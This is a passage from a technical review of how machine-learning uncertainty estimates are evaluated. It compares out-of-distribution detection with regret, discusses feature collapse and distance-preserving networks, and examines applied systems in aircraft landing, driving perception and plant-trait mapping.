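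The choice of calibration data matters even without a deliberate shift. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on measurements from the same jet engines they had trained on, the coverage of plain conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. Calibrating on whole drives held out from training would prevent the same mistake with the car's camera.

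## Out-of-distribution detection as evidence about uncertainty

In the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, feature density often revealed that the images had changed without identifying the ones on which the intervals failed. Many studies of epistemic uncertainty test only whether it reveals such a change. This test, out-of-distribution detection, is as convenient as a density check because it needs no true values for the unfamiliar inputs, but it provides just as little evidence about error.

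### The detection task and AUROC

A detection test mixes inputs from the training source with inputs from elsewhere and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty. The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every uncertainty threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs above the threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

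Suppose the camera's network outputs standard deviations of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5 metres for four daytime images, and 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 metres for three night images. The night image has the higher uncertainty in nine of the 12 possible night-day pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing all seven standard deviations by 100 would not change the AUROC, although nearly every interval would then be too narrow to contain the true distance.

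The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that AUROC reflects both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test. For example, a network could separate night from day almost perfectly and still fail to flag tunnels as unfamiliar.

### Why researchers treat detection as evidence

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as high for an input the model has not seen and lower once that input is added to the training set. The usual argument is that a network trained only on daytime images should therefore be more uncertain about night images than about daytime ones.

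Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, link epistemic uncertainty to density even more directly. They split the density of a training example into two factors,

$$p(x,y)=\underbrace{p(y\mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}\;\underbrace{p(x)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

and treat epistemic uncertainty as a matter of how unusual the input is. If that is right, a detection test measures epistemic uncertainty almost directly. But a straight-line model can be rightly confident in a gap between two clusters of data, so an unusual input is not always one about which the model knows little.

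*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that out-of-distribution detection need not involve the predictive model. A separate program that only distinguishes night images from day images could have an AUROC of 1 and contain no information about the depth network's errors.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good out-of-distribution detection. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six classification algorithms on three synthetic datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four deep-learning methods consistently gave higher uncertainty farther from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalizing beyond their datasets.

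They also explain why the two goals can conflict. If the only observation so far belongs to class 1, the unbiased estimate of the probability of class 1 is 100%, with zero variance. A flat prior gives a more sensible estimate of two thirds, but that estimate is biased towards one half. This bias is desirable where data are scarce and hardly matters where they are plentiful.

### Regret and the best score for each task

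Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, test epistemic uncertainty against regret and compare the results with those of detection and other common tests. Regret is the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. That predictor knows the true distribution of outcomes for each input, but not which outcome will occur. For squared error, it predicts the true mean $m(x)$, so the expected error of a model that predicts $\mu(x)$ is

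$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\mid x\big]}_{T(x),\ \text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}_{A(x),\ \text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\mu(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{E(x),\ \text{regret}} .$$

For example, the scenes that could have produced an image might have an average distance of 20 metres, with a variance of 1. If the network predicts 22 metres, its expected squared error is 5, of which 4 is regret.

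In a Bayesian model with correct assumptions, the epistemic variance equals the average regret over the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. Epistemic variance is therefore meant to estimate regret. Regret also includes systematic errors, such as the flattened peaks in kernel regression, which reported uncertainty usually leaves out.

Paplhám and colleagues then ask which score would be best for each task if everything were known.

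| Task | Decision | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flag inputs from another source | $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ |
| Selective prediction | Withhold predictions to reduce total error | $T(x)=A(x)+E(x)$ |
| Regret task | Withhold predictions to reduce avoidable error | $E(x)$ |

In the two withholding tasks, removing the inputs with the largest values of a quantity leaves the lowest average of that quantity over the remaining inputs. For detection, suppose a detector may flag at most 5% of familiar inputs. Flagging a small region flags familiar inputs in proportion to $p_{\text{old}}$ and unfamiliar inputs in proportion to $p_{\text{new}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector catches the most unfamiliar inputs within the 5% limit if it starts with the regions where $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$ is highest.

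This is the same density ratio that reweighted conformal prediction uses, and it doesn't depend on outcomes, predictions or errors. Ten times as many training images from the same source would usually reduce the regret but leave the ratio unchanged. If the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space, the ratio is a constant divided by the training density, so the same ranking of inputs scores best on both out-of-distribution detection and a density check.

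Three invented images show how far apart the tasks can be.

| Image | Density ratio | Noise variance | Regret | Total expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant car in daylight | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Reflections on a wet road | 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Empty, well-lit tunnel | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best out-of-distribution detector flags the tunnel first, even though the network measures it accurately. Selective prediction withholds the distant car first, and the regret task withholds the wet road first.

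Paplhám and colleagues also prove that selective prediction and the regret task belong to one family. To limit both total error and regret, a user should withhold predictions for which $(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)$ is too high, with $\lambda$ between ½ (selective prediction) and 1 (the regret task). Out-of-distribution detection is outside this family because no value of $\lambda$ adds the density of the inputs to this expression.

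### A one-dimensional example

Paplhám and colleagues adapted the wavy curve from the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues so that they could calculate every score exactly. The inputs run from 0.01 to 1, and the true function closely follows

$$g(x)=\Big(1-0.8\,e^{-((x-0.3)/0.08)^2}\Big)\sin\!\left(\frac{0.2}{(x+0.16)^3}\right).$$

The curve has fast waves at the left end and smaller ones around 0.3. The noise variance is $4x^4+0.001$, so the noise is strong at the right end. The training density rises in proportion to $x$, except around 0.4, where it drops to 2% of that level. The model is a Bayesian linear regression on several hundred bump-shaped functions, trained on 50 points. The model can represent the true function, so none of the regret comes from a wrong model family. The new inputs are spread evenly.

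For each task, Paplhám and colleagues selected the 20% of new inputs with the highest scores. The selected inputs were in the noisy region for selective prediction, where the fitted curve was wrong for the regret task, and where there were few training points for detection. They report overlap as intersection divided by union. Converted to the share of each selection that also appears in the other, the overlap was about 41% between selective prediction and the regret task, and at most 2% between selective prediction and detection. Two random selections of this size would share about 20%.

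Regret and detection shared at most about half of their selections. Much of the regret must therefore be outside the sparsest fifth of the range. Some of it is in the noisy region, where training data is densest but each point provides little information about the curve.

The regret here comes from a single training set. It is zero wherever the fitted curve crosses the true one, and no model could predict where that happens. Even a perfectly specified posterior variance would therefore match the regret only partly. Still, the comparison shows that an exact density ratio and an exact regret can select quite different inputs.

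### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Measuring regret on real data requires the distribution of outcomes for each input, not just one outcome. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treated the spread of their answers as the true distribution. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Eight smaller datasets from the DCIC collection cover subjects such as plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several guesses of the person's age.

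They tested 14 uncertainty methods, plus one more on DCIC. On CIFAR-10H, regret is the extra logarithmic loss compared with the distribution of human labels. The regret score in the table measures how well a method's epistemic uncertainty ranks its own regret, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The similar images come from CIFAR-100, and the very different ones include digits, textures and places. Ranks are in brackets.

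| Method | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images | Regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% rate | 0.834 (8) | 0.874 (8) | 0.540 (10) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
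| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) |

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses feature density as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. SNGP puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network, and SWAG samples networks from the late stages of training. SWAG and SNGP were among the worst methods at out-of-distribution detection but among the best at ranking regret.

The reversal was stronger on DCIC. DDU had the highest average AUROC there, 0.921, but its average regret score of 0.949 was hardly better than random and ranked 14th of 15. When the networks were trained on one label per image instead of the full spread of labels, DDU still had the best AUROC but ranked ninth on regret.

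The next table gives the rank correlations between how different tasks rank the methods. Where there are two numbers, the first is for similar images and the second for very different ones. Active learning is the task of choosing which inputs to label next.

| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
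| Detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, repeated training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The regret ranking was stable between training runs on CIFAR-10H, so chance differences in training do not explain its low correlation with detection. But with only 14 methods, correlations below 0.53 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a moderate relationship could go undetected.

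Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under three losses correlated with one another at only 0.25 to 0.44. Regret measured by wrong classifications correlated more strongly with detection of similar images (0.53) than with regret under either of the other two losses.

The regret score also does not measure how large the regret is, so a method can score well because its mistakes are easy to find. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network was best at ranking its own regret, but it had the third-lowest accuracy and the most regret left after withholding predictions.

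Selective prediction agreed closely with the regret task on most datasets because total error and regret ranked the images similarly. This is useful because selective prediction needs only one label per input. The agreement can break down when a model is close to the best possible and most of its remaining error is noise. On one DCIC tree dataset, where regret was only 23% of total error, the correlation between the two tasks fell to 0.25.

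Separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helped little on the two DCIC datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, although they should help most in such cases. Typically, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was only 4% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate on one dataset and 9% closer on the other.

Active learning is a poor substitute for measuring regret. On DCIC, choosing images to label by their true regret generally did no better than choosing at random. A label helps most if it improves predictions for many other inputs, and an image with high regret may be unlike all the others.

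### What carries over to regression

The definition of regret and the best score for each task apply to regression without change, and the one-dimensional example is a regression problem. The rankings of methods may not carry over, because CIFAR-10H and DCIC are classification datasets. APPA-REAL is the closest to regression because the task is to predict a number, the person's age, although the networks predicted a probability for every age from 0 to 100. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on this dataset by absolute error.

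Detection and regret agreed better on the ages, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47, but these fell to 0.17 and 0.02 with one training label per image. Even in the main experiment, some methods did well on one measure and badly on the other. PostNet, which estimates a density for each class, was the best at ranking its own regret but 12th at detecting faces without a human age, such as those of dolls and animals. It was also the least accurate method, with an average error of 8.3 years, compared with about 6 years for most of the others.

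The result for the age dataset changes when the score includes the size of the regret. The methods with the least regret left after withholding predictions were mostly the ones that best detected the doll and animal faces, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The same comparison on CIFAR-10H gave only 0.14. There is therefore good evidence that detection and regret agree only weakly for classification, but one age dataset is not enough to show whether the same is true for regression.

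Measuring regret for the car's camera would be harder than collecting more guesses about a face, because scanning one scene repeatedly shows the scanner's noise, not the range of distances that could have produced the same image. A simulator could generate many scenes that look almost alike, but we would have to assume that its scenes resemble real ones.

DDU also did badly at out-of-distribution detection on the age data. Its AUROC for photographs of objects and places was 0.223, so in more than three quarters of pairs of a face and an unrelated photograph, it assigned the unrelated photograph a higher density. Those photographs had smaller feature values, which may have put them near the centre of the fitted Gaussians, where density is highest.

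### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Researchers had already seen a similar failure in densities of whole images. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, and many can calculate a likelihood, the density they assign to a given image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles. All three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) confirmed this for one kind of model and found the same result after training on pictures of clothing and testing on handwritten digits.

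Later work linked the failure to simplicity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images got the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest, and *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) gives a similar account. The reason is visible in the average log-likelihood that a model $p$ gives to data from another source $q$:

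$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]=-H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the new data are, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how much they differ from the model's distribution. If the new data vary little enough, their low entropy can outweigh even a large divergence.

A model whose density is exactly right can still assign higher likelihoods to images that are obviously different from its training data. For example, if the training data are small colour images whose 3,072 pixel values are independent standard Gaussians, new images whose values have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 have a higher average log-likelihood, by about 0.495 per value or 1,520 in total.

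*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains this by distinguishing the region of highest density from the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. In the Gaussian example, density is highest at the uniform image in the centre, but training images lie about 55 units away. There is so much more space at that distance that almost no samples fall near the centre.

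They therefore proposed a test that compares the likelihoods of new data with those usual for training data and treats unusually high values, as well as low ones, as suspicious. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used a related idea and concluded that when likelihood tests fail, the generative model is not necessarily uncalibrated.

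Another remedy corrects the likelihood for the image's complexity. *Input complexity* reports that this detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than the best methods of its time. The correction works much like dividing by a second density. The best possible detector also uses a ratio of two densities, and that ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

A density check based on such a likelihood would treat images of house numbers as well covered by training images of animals and vehicles. A regression model that was rightly uncertain about the house numbers would fail the check. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem in the Gaussian example, because the uniform image is about 55 units from every training image, while two ordinary images are about 78 units apart.

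### Feature collapse

Measuring density in a network's features avoids many of the problems of measuring it in pixels, but an unfamiliar input can have the same features as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen because training optimizes the features only for predicting the outcome, so they may lose the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

Suppose a network has two inputs, and the second is always 0 in training. The network may learn to use only the first, so its feature is $z=x_1$. A new input of $(1,10)$ then has the same feature as the training input $(1,0)$, so any density estimate based on $z$ gives both the same density.

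If the outcome depends only on $x_1$, the collapse spoils detection but adds no regret. If the outcome also depends on $x_2$, the prediction may be badly wrong even though the feature density looks normal. Detection tests penalize the collapse equally in both cases.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest that an uncertainty estimate built separately from the classifier can do better, because the classifier discards information that would reveal an unusual input. *On the Practicality* describes ways to make the network keep more information. One method adds a second output that reconstructs the input, and another uses layers that cannot lose information. But keeping everything in the image can bring back the likelihood problem, so a useful density has to ignore some differences between images and preserve others.

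### Networks that preserve distances

Deep deterministic uncertainty tries to prevent feature collapse by keeping distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. With $f$ as the part of the network that computes the features, the requirement is

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\le d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\le K_U\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

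Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with residual layers, which compute $x+g(x)$, and used spectral normalization to limit how much $g(x)$ could change when $x$ changed. Spectral normalization rescales each layer's weights when their largest stretching factor exceeds a limit. After training, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the features. Low density under this mixture indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the classifier's predicted probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

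The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the ensemble, it gives the better of two uncertainty scores.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.909 |

DDU, which uses a single network, roughly matched the ensemble. On a harder test with photographs chosen to confuse classifiers, its AUROC was 0.594 with a residual network, compared with 0.555 for an ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual layers and was trained without the constraint, DDU's AUROC was 0.517, compared with 0.566 for an ensemble.

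Mukhoti and colleagues take the VGG-16 result as support for the distance constraint. But the two networks also differ in their basic design, and the researchers acknowledge that residual layers alone may explain part of the benefit. *On the Practicality* found that for some of these techniques, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to detection or calibration.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak for deep networks. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which presents an extended version of SNGP, gives the limits for a stack of residual layers. If each $g$ changes distances by a factor of at most $\alpha<1$, then $n$ layers together change them by a factor between

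$$(1-\alpha)^n\quad\text{and}\quad(1+\alpha)^n .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten layers, the limits are about 0.001 and 58, so two inputs could still move a thousand times closer together. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) adds that most researchers get better results with $\alpha$ above 1, where the guarantee no longer holds.

Image networks also shrink the image as it passes through them, which discards detail. If a layer keeps every second pixel, a row of alternating black and white pixels can become identical to an all-black one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) leaves out one such reduction to preserve detail, and reports nearly ideal uncertainty on a two-dimensional toy problem. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) runs into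 the same problem in a regression task, because a residual layer can't simply add its input to its output if the two have different numbers of dimensions.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that the constraint can even cause collapse, because a tighter upper limit packs the features more closely around their average. But closer packing doesn't necessarily mean collapse. Dividing every feature by ten also packs them closely, yet it doesn't change which inputs are neighbours, and a Gaussian fitted to the features adapts to the new scale.

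A more basic difficulty is that the constraint preserves pixel distances, which poorly reflect how similar two scenes are. *A Simple Approach* says that strictly preserving distance is impossible and probably undesirable. The network has to ignore some large differences between images to predict well, and the constraint doesn't distinguish these from the differences that matter.

The 2026 benchmark gives little reason to expect that preserving distances will fix uncertainty estimates in general. DDU and SNGP both use spectral normalization to preserve distances, but on CIFAR-10H DDU was much better at out-of-distribution detection and SNGP was somewhat better at ranking regret. For regression, the most direct evidence is the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, where a distance-preserving constraint did not consistently help.

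## Applied systems in aviation, driving and remote sensing

Developers of practical systems rarely know the true function or have several labels for each image, so they check uncertainty estimates against the evidence their application provides. They can use the known shape of the runway for a landing system, labelled objects in road recordings for a driving system, and field measurements of leaves for a plant-mapping system.

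### A landing system with uncertainty for each runway corner

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate an aircraft's position and orientation from a camera image. A neural network locates the runway's four corners in the image. An optimization step then uses the corners' known real-world positions to find the position and orientation that would make them appear there.

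For each corner, the network gives a score $h_{ij}$ to every cell of a coarse grid over the image. It then converts the scores to probabilities and takes the average position. For the horizontal coordinate,

$$\hat x=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{h_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l}e^{h_{kl}}} .$$

This average can fall between cells, so the prediction can be more precise than the grid. Another layer outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, learned through a likelihood loss as in a mean-and-variance network. The system has no ensemble or density estimate to provide epistemic uncertainty.

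Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a dataset of runway images with varied lighting, distances and approach angles. They cropped its 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images to 224 by 224 pixels. The three networks they used had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels.

They compared uncertainty with error for the network with an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel, and its calibration curve, which plots observed against nominal coverage, was close to the diagonal. The network was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true standard deviations are 1.2 times the reported ones, the original 90% intervals contain about 83% of the true coordinates.

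The loss function may explain some of the overconfidence. The published formula gives the logarithm of the variance twice its usual weight, so the standard deviation that minimizes the loss would be about 29% too small. The doubled weight could be a misprint, though.

The calibration curve is an average over all validation images, so it could hide poor coverage for distant or dimly lit runways. Valentin and colleagues describe randomly splitting the training images into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Both sets could then contain similar views of the same runway, which would make the calibration look better than it would be at a new airport. The researchers did not compare the uncertainties with training data density.

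### The integrity monitor

Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They therefore added a monitor based on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver with more measurements than it needs can check whether they are consistent with one position. The monitor can do the same because four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns.

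The monitor finds the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, and calculates where the corners should then appear in the image. If $r_i$ is the remaining gap in coordinate $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the reported standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the errors are independent and follow the predicted Gaussians, $s$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $8-6=2$ degrees of freedom. The probability that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is then

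$$P(s>t)=e^{-t/2}.$$

A threshold of 9.21 therefore gives false alarms on 1% of normal images. If every true standard deviation is $c$ times the reported one, $s$ is $c^2$ times too large, and a planned false alarm rate of $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha^{1/c^2}$.

| True ÷ reported standard deviation | False alarms, 1% planned | False alarms, 0.001% planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.2 | 4.1% | 0.034% |
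| 2.0 | 32% | 5.6% |

Without the 20% correction, false alarms are about four times as frequent as planned with the looser threshold and 34 times as frequent with the stricter one. A practical monitor would need a strict threshold because the system can process at least 30 images a second.

Understated uncertainty can also cause missed faults if the developers raise the threshold to stop the false alarms. Suppose the true standard deviations are twice the reported ones in rain but correct in clear weather. Bringing false alarms in rain back to 1% would require raising the threshold to 36.8. In clear weather, a fault that shifts the gaps by five standard deviations would trigger the alarm about 16% of the time, compared with 98% at the original threshold.

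Valentin and colleagues correctly say that understated uncertainty causes excess alarms, but they get the effect of slightly overstated uncertainty backwards when they say it makes the monitor more sensitive and causes more false alarms. Their published pseudocode also rejects an image when the chi-squared probability density is high, which would reject the most consistent predictions. They probably meant the cumulative probability.

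They tested the monitor on only one kind of fault, modelled on a real mistake in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they introduced this error into the predictions for the validation images, the resulting values of $s$ were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The monitor cannot detect corner errors that are consistent with a different position and orientation. For example, if all four corners shift by the same small amount, the result looks almost identical to a slight change in camera angle. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated. Unfamiliar conditions such as glare might well affect all four corners together.

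The monitor, like a density check, does not need the aircraft's true position. The known runway shape also provides some evidence about the error in each image, which density does not. Kim and Huang used a second camera for a similar purpose.

### Density-aware calibration for object detection

*Query2Uncertainty* describes a way to use density to correct uncertainty, and tests it on two networks that detect objects around a car. One uses six cameras and the other LiDAR, a laser scanner. For each object, the network predicts a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a 3D box. Predicting the box is a regression task, and the network outputs a variance for the box's centre and size and a similar measure for its heading.

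The method fits a density model to the 256 features of correctly detected training objects. For a new object, let $d$ be the log density relative to its usual value. The corrected variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=(a\sigma^2+b)\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(k\,d)\big),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are numbers fitted to calibration data. The hyperbolic tangent stays between $-1$ and $1$, so $\gamma$ limits the effect of density. With the chosen values of 0.15 for LiDAR and 0.3 for the cameras, density can raise the standard deviation by at most about 7% and 14%. Such a correction could not fix uncertainties that are too small by a factor of almost two, like MonoProb's.

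The training and test data came from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The researchers used 40% of its validation set for calibration and the rest for testing. For most of the tests under distribution shift, they added simulated corruptions such as fog, snow and motion blur. In another test, they trained and calibrated the camera network on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore.

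The table compares ordinary recalibration, which rescales all variances by a constant, with the density-aware version. Both use separate settings for each class of object. The figures are miscalibration areas in per cent (0 is perfect), with ordinary recalibration first.

| Test | Box centre | Box size | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, clean | 1.69 / 1.54 | 2.14 / 2.14 | 8.10 / 8.10 |
| Cameras, corrupted | 3.78 / 3.55 | 4.23 / 4.22 | 10.29 / 9.53 |
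| Cameras, Boston to Singapore | 8.58 / 8.44 | 7.47 / 7.36 | 9.77 / 9.16 |
| LiDAR, clean | 1.53 / 1.52 | 1.92 / 1.76 | 6.04 / 6.04 |
| LiDAR, corrupted | 5.26 / 4.04 | 5.10 / 3.94 | 8.38 / 8.11 |

Density helped most with corrupted LiDAR data, where it reduced the miscalibration of the centre and size by about 23%. With corrupted camera images, it reduced the miscalibration of the centre by only 6%. Even after this correction, the centre's miscalibration was more than twice as high on corrupted data as on clean data for both networks. In the move between cities, the only real-world shift, density made little difference to the miscalibration of the centre and size.

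These averages include some failures. In the supplement to *Query2Uncertainty*, density halved the centre's miscalibration for LiDAR in snow, from 4.51% to 2.24%, but raised it from 7.63% to 8.95% under spatial misalignment. If this corruption moves the whole scan, each object may look familiar but be in the wrong place, and feature density would not reveal the error. Size calibration improved under the same corruption, which fits this explanation.

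Using density slightly worsened the centre's calibration for the camera network in simulated darkness, from 2.91% to 2.95%. A feature density model therefore might not fix the depth network's uncertainty at night.

Classification needs a separate test, which compares the network's confidence with the share of its detections that match a real object. On corrupted data, density reduced the best average calibration error only slightly, from 7.45% to 7.21% for cameras and from 7.04% to 6.78% for LiDAR. The improvement was larger in the move from Boston to Singapore (5.14% to 3.65%) and in simulated darkness (8.39% to 6.50%), even though density did not help with the box centres in the dark.

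The difference may arise because the classification test includes false detections. The density model learned only from correctly detected objects, so it may be better at recognizing false detections than at judging how far a correct box is from its true position. The box test includes only detections whose centres are within 2 metres of a real object, so it leaves out larger errors. Neither test counts pedestrians whom the network misses entirely.

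A much simpler baseline makes the variance a linear function of the object's distance from the car. With separate settings for each class, its miscalibration for the camera network's box centres was 2.41% on clean data, slightly higher than with ordinary recalibration. On corrupted data, it rose to 7.37%, almost twice as high as with ordinary recalibration. Good calibration on clean data was therefore a poor predictor of which method would stay well calibrated on corrupted data.

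Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did far worse even on clean camera data, with miscalibration of 28.9% and 35.9% for the box centre. Both methods need to match boxes from several predictions, and the matching often merged neighbouring objects. The poor results may be due more to this matching than to the uncertainty methods.

The researchers also showed that feature density fell as they brightened the images, so it responded to the shift. They did not report box calibration separately for low-density and high-density objects, so the results don't show whether the correction helped where data were sparse.

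### Feature density for occupancy

*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification task called occupancy prediction. The network divides the space around a car into half-metre cubes and labels each one as empty or as one of 16 other classes. *OCCUQ* measures epistemic uncertainty by feature density, as deep deterministic uncertainty does.

Their main test was whether average uncertainty was higher for scenes with corrupted camera images than for clean ones. The AUROC was 0.802 for feature density, 0.696 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.630 for dropout. When they corrupted only the front camera and tried to locate the affected region, the scores fell to 0.578, 0.553 and 0.512. Feature density was therefore often able to separate corrupted scenes from clean ones, but was only slightly better than chance at locating the corruption within a scene.

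Heidrich and colleagues also tested how residual layers affect detection. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.674 in their five-layer design but raised it slightly, from 0.758 to 0.770, in a three-layer design.

A separate test used feature density to adjust the network's confidence in its labels. On corrupted images, this roughly halved the expected calibration error compared with a fixed adjustment, from 0.0352 to 0.0171. The ensemble, adjusted by its own uncertainty, had an almost identical error of 0.0173. On clean images, the ensemble had the lower error, at 0.0154 compared with 0.0199 for the density method. The density method was clearly better at detection but had almost no advantage in calibration.

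Its main practical advantage is that it needs less time and memory. It took 0.45 seconds per prediction and 7.1 gigabytes of memory, while the ensemble took 2.11 seconds and 35.5 gigabytes. The published calibration scores are averages over many cubes, so they do not show whether density identifies which individual cubes the network mislabels. They also provide no evidence about regression, because the network does not predict a distance or any other continuous quantity.

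### Plant traits from reflected light

Research on plant mapping links distance from the training data more closely to regression error. In *Uncertainty Assessment in Deep Learning-based Plant Trait Retrievals from Hyperspectral data*, Cherif, Kattenborn and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to predict six plant traits, such as leaf nitrogen and chlorophyll content. The network's input is a spectrum, the amount of light that plants reflect at each of 1,522 wavelengths.

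Cherif and colleagues combined 50 datasets from forests, grasslands, shrublands and farms. They held out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 49 and recorded the errors on the held-out one. For each held-out spectrum, they also calculated a version of Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index, using the median distance to the 50 nearest training spectra instead of the distance to the nearest one. The distance between spectra $x$ and $z$ is

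$$d(x,z)=1-\frac{x\cdot z}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert},$$

which depends on the shape of a spectrum but not its overall brightness. They calculated a second index in the same way from the network's features.

They then used quantile regression to predict, from these two indices, a bound that 95% of absolute errors should stay below. Unlike a density map, this method uses actual errors to learn how uncertainty should change with distance. The index based on the original spectra had a much stronger effect than the one based on features, possibly because of feature collapse. For leaf mass per area, for example, the coefficients were 53.7 and 7.1.

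The bounds contained about 95% of the errors for every trait. But Cherif and colleagues fitted the bounds on 80% of the held-out predictions and tested them on the other 20%, which appear to come from the same 50 datasets, so the bounds may contain fewer of the errors on a new dataset. Also holding out whole datasets when fitting the bounds would test this.

They also calculated the ENCE, which is harder to interpret here because it compares reported uncertainty with the root-mean-square error, while their method reports a 95% bound. For Gaussian errors, a correct 95% bound is 1.96 times the root-mean-square error, so its ENCE would be $1-1/1.96\approx0.49$ instead of zero.

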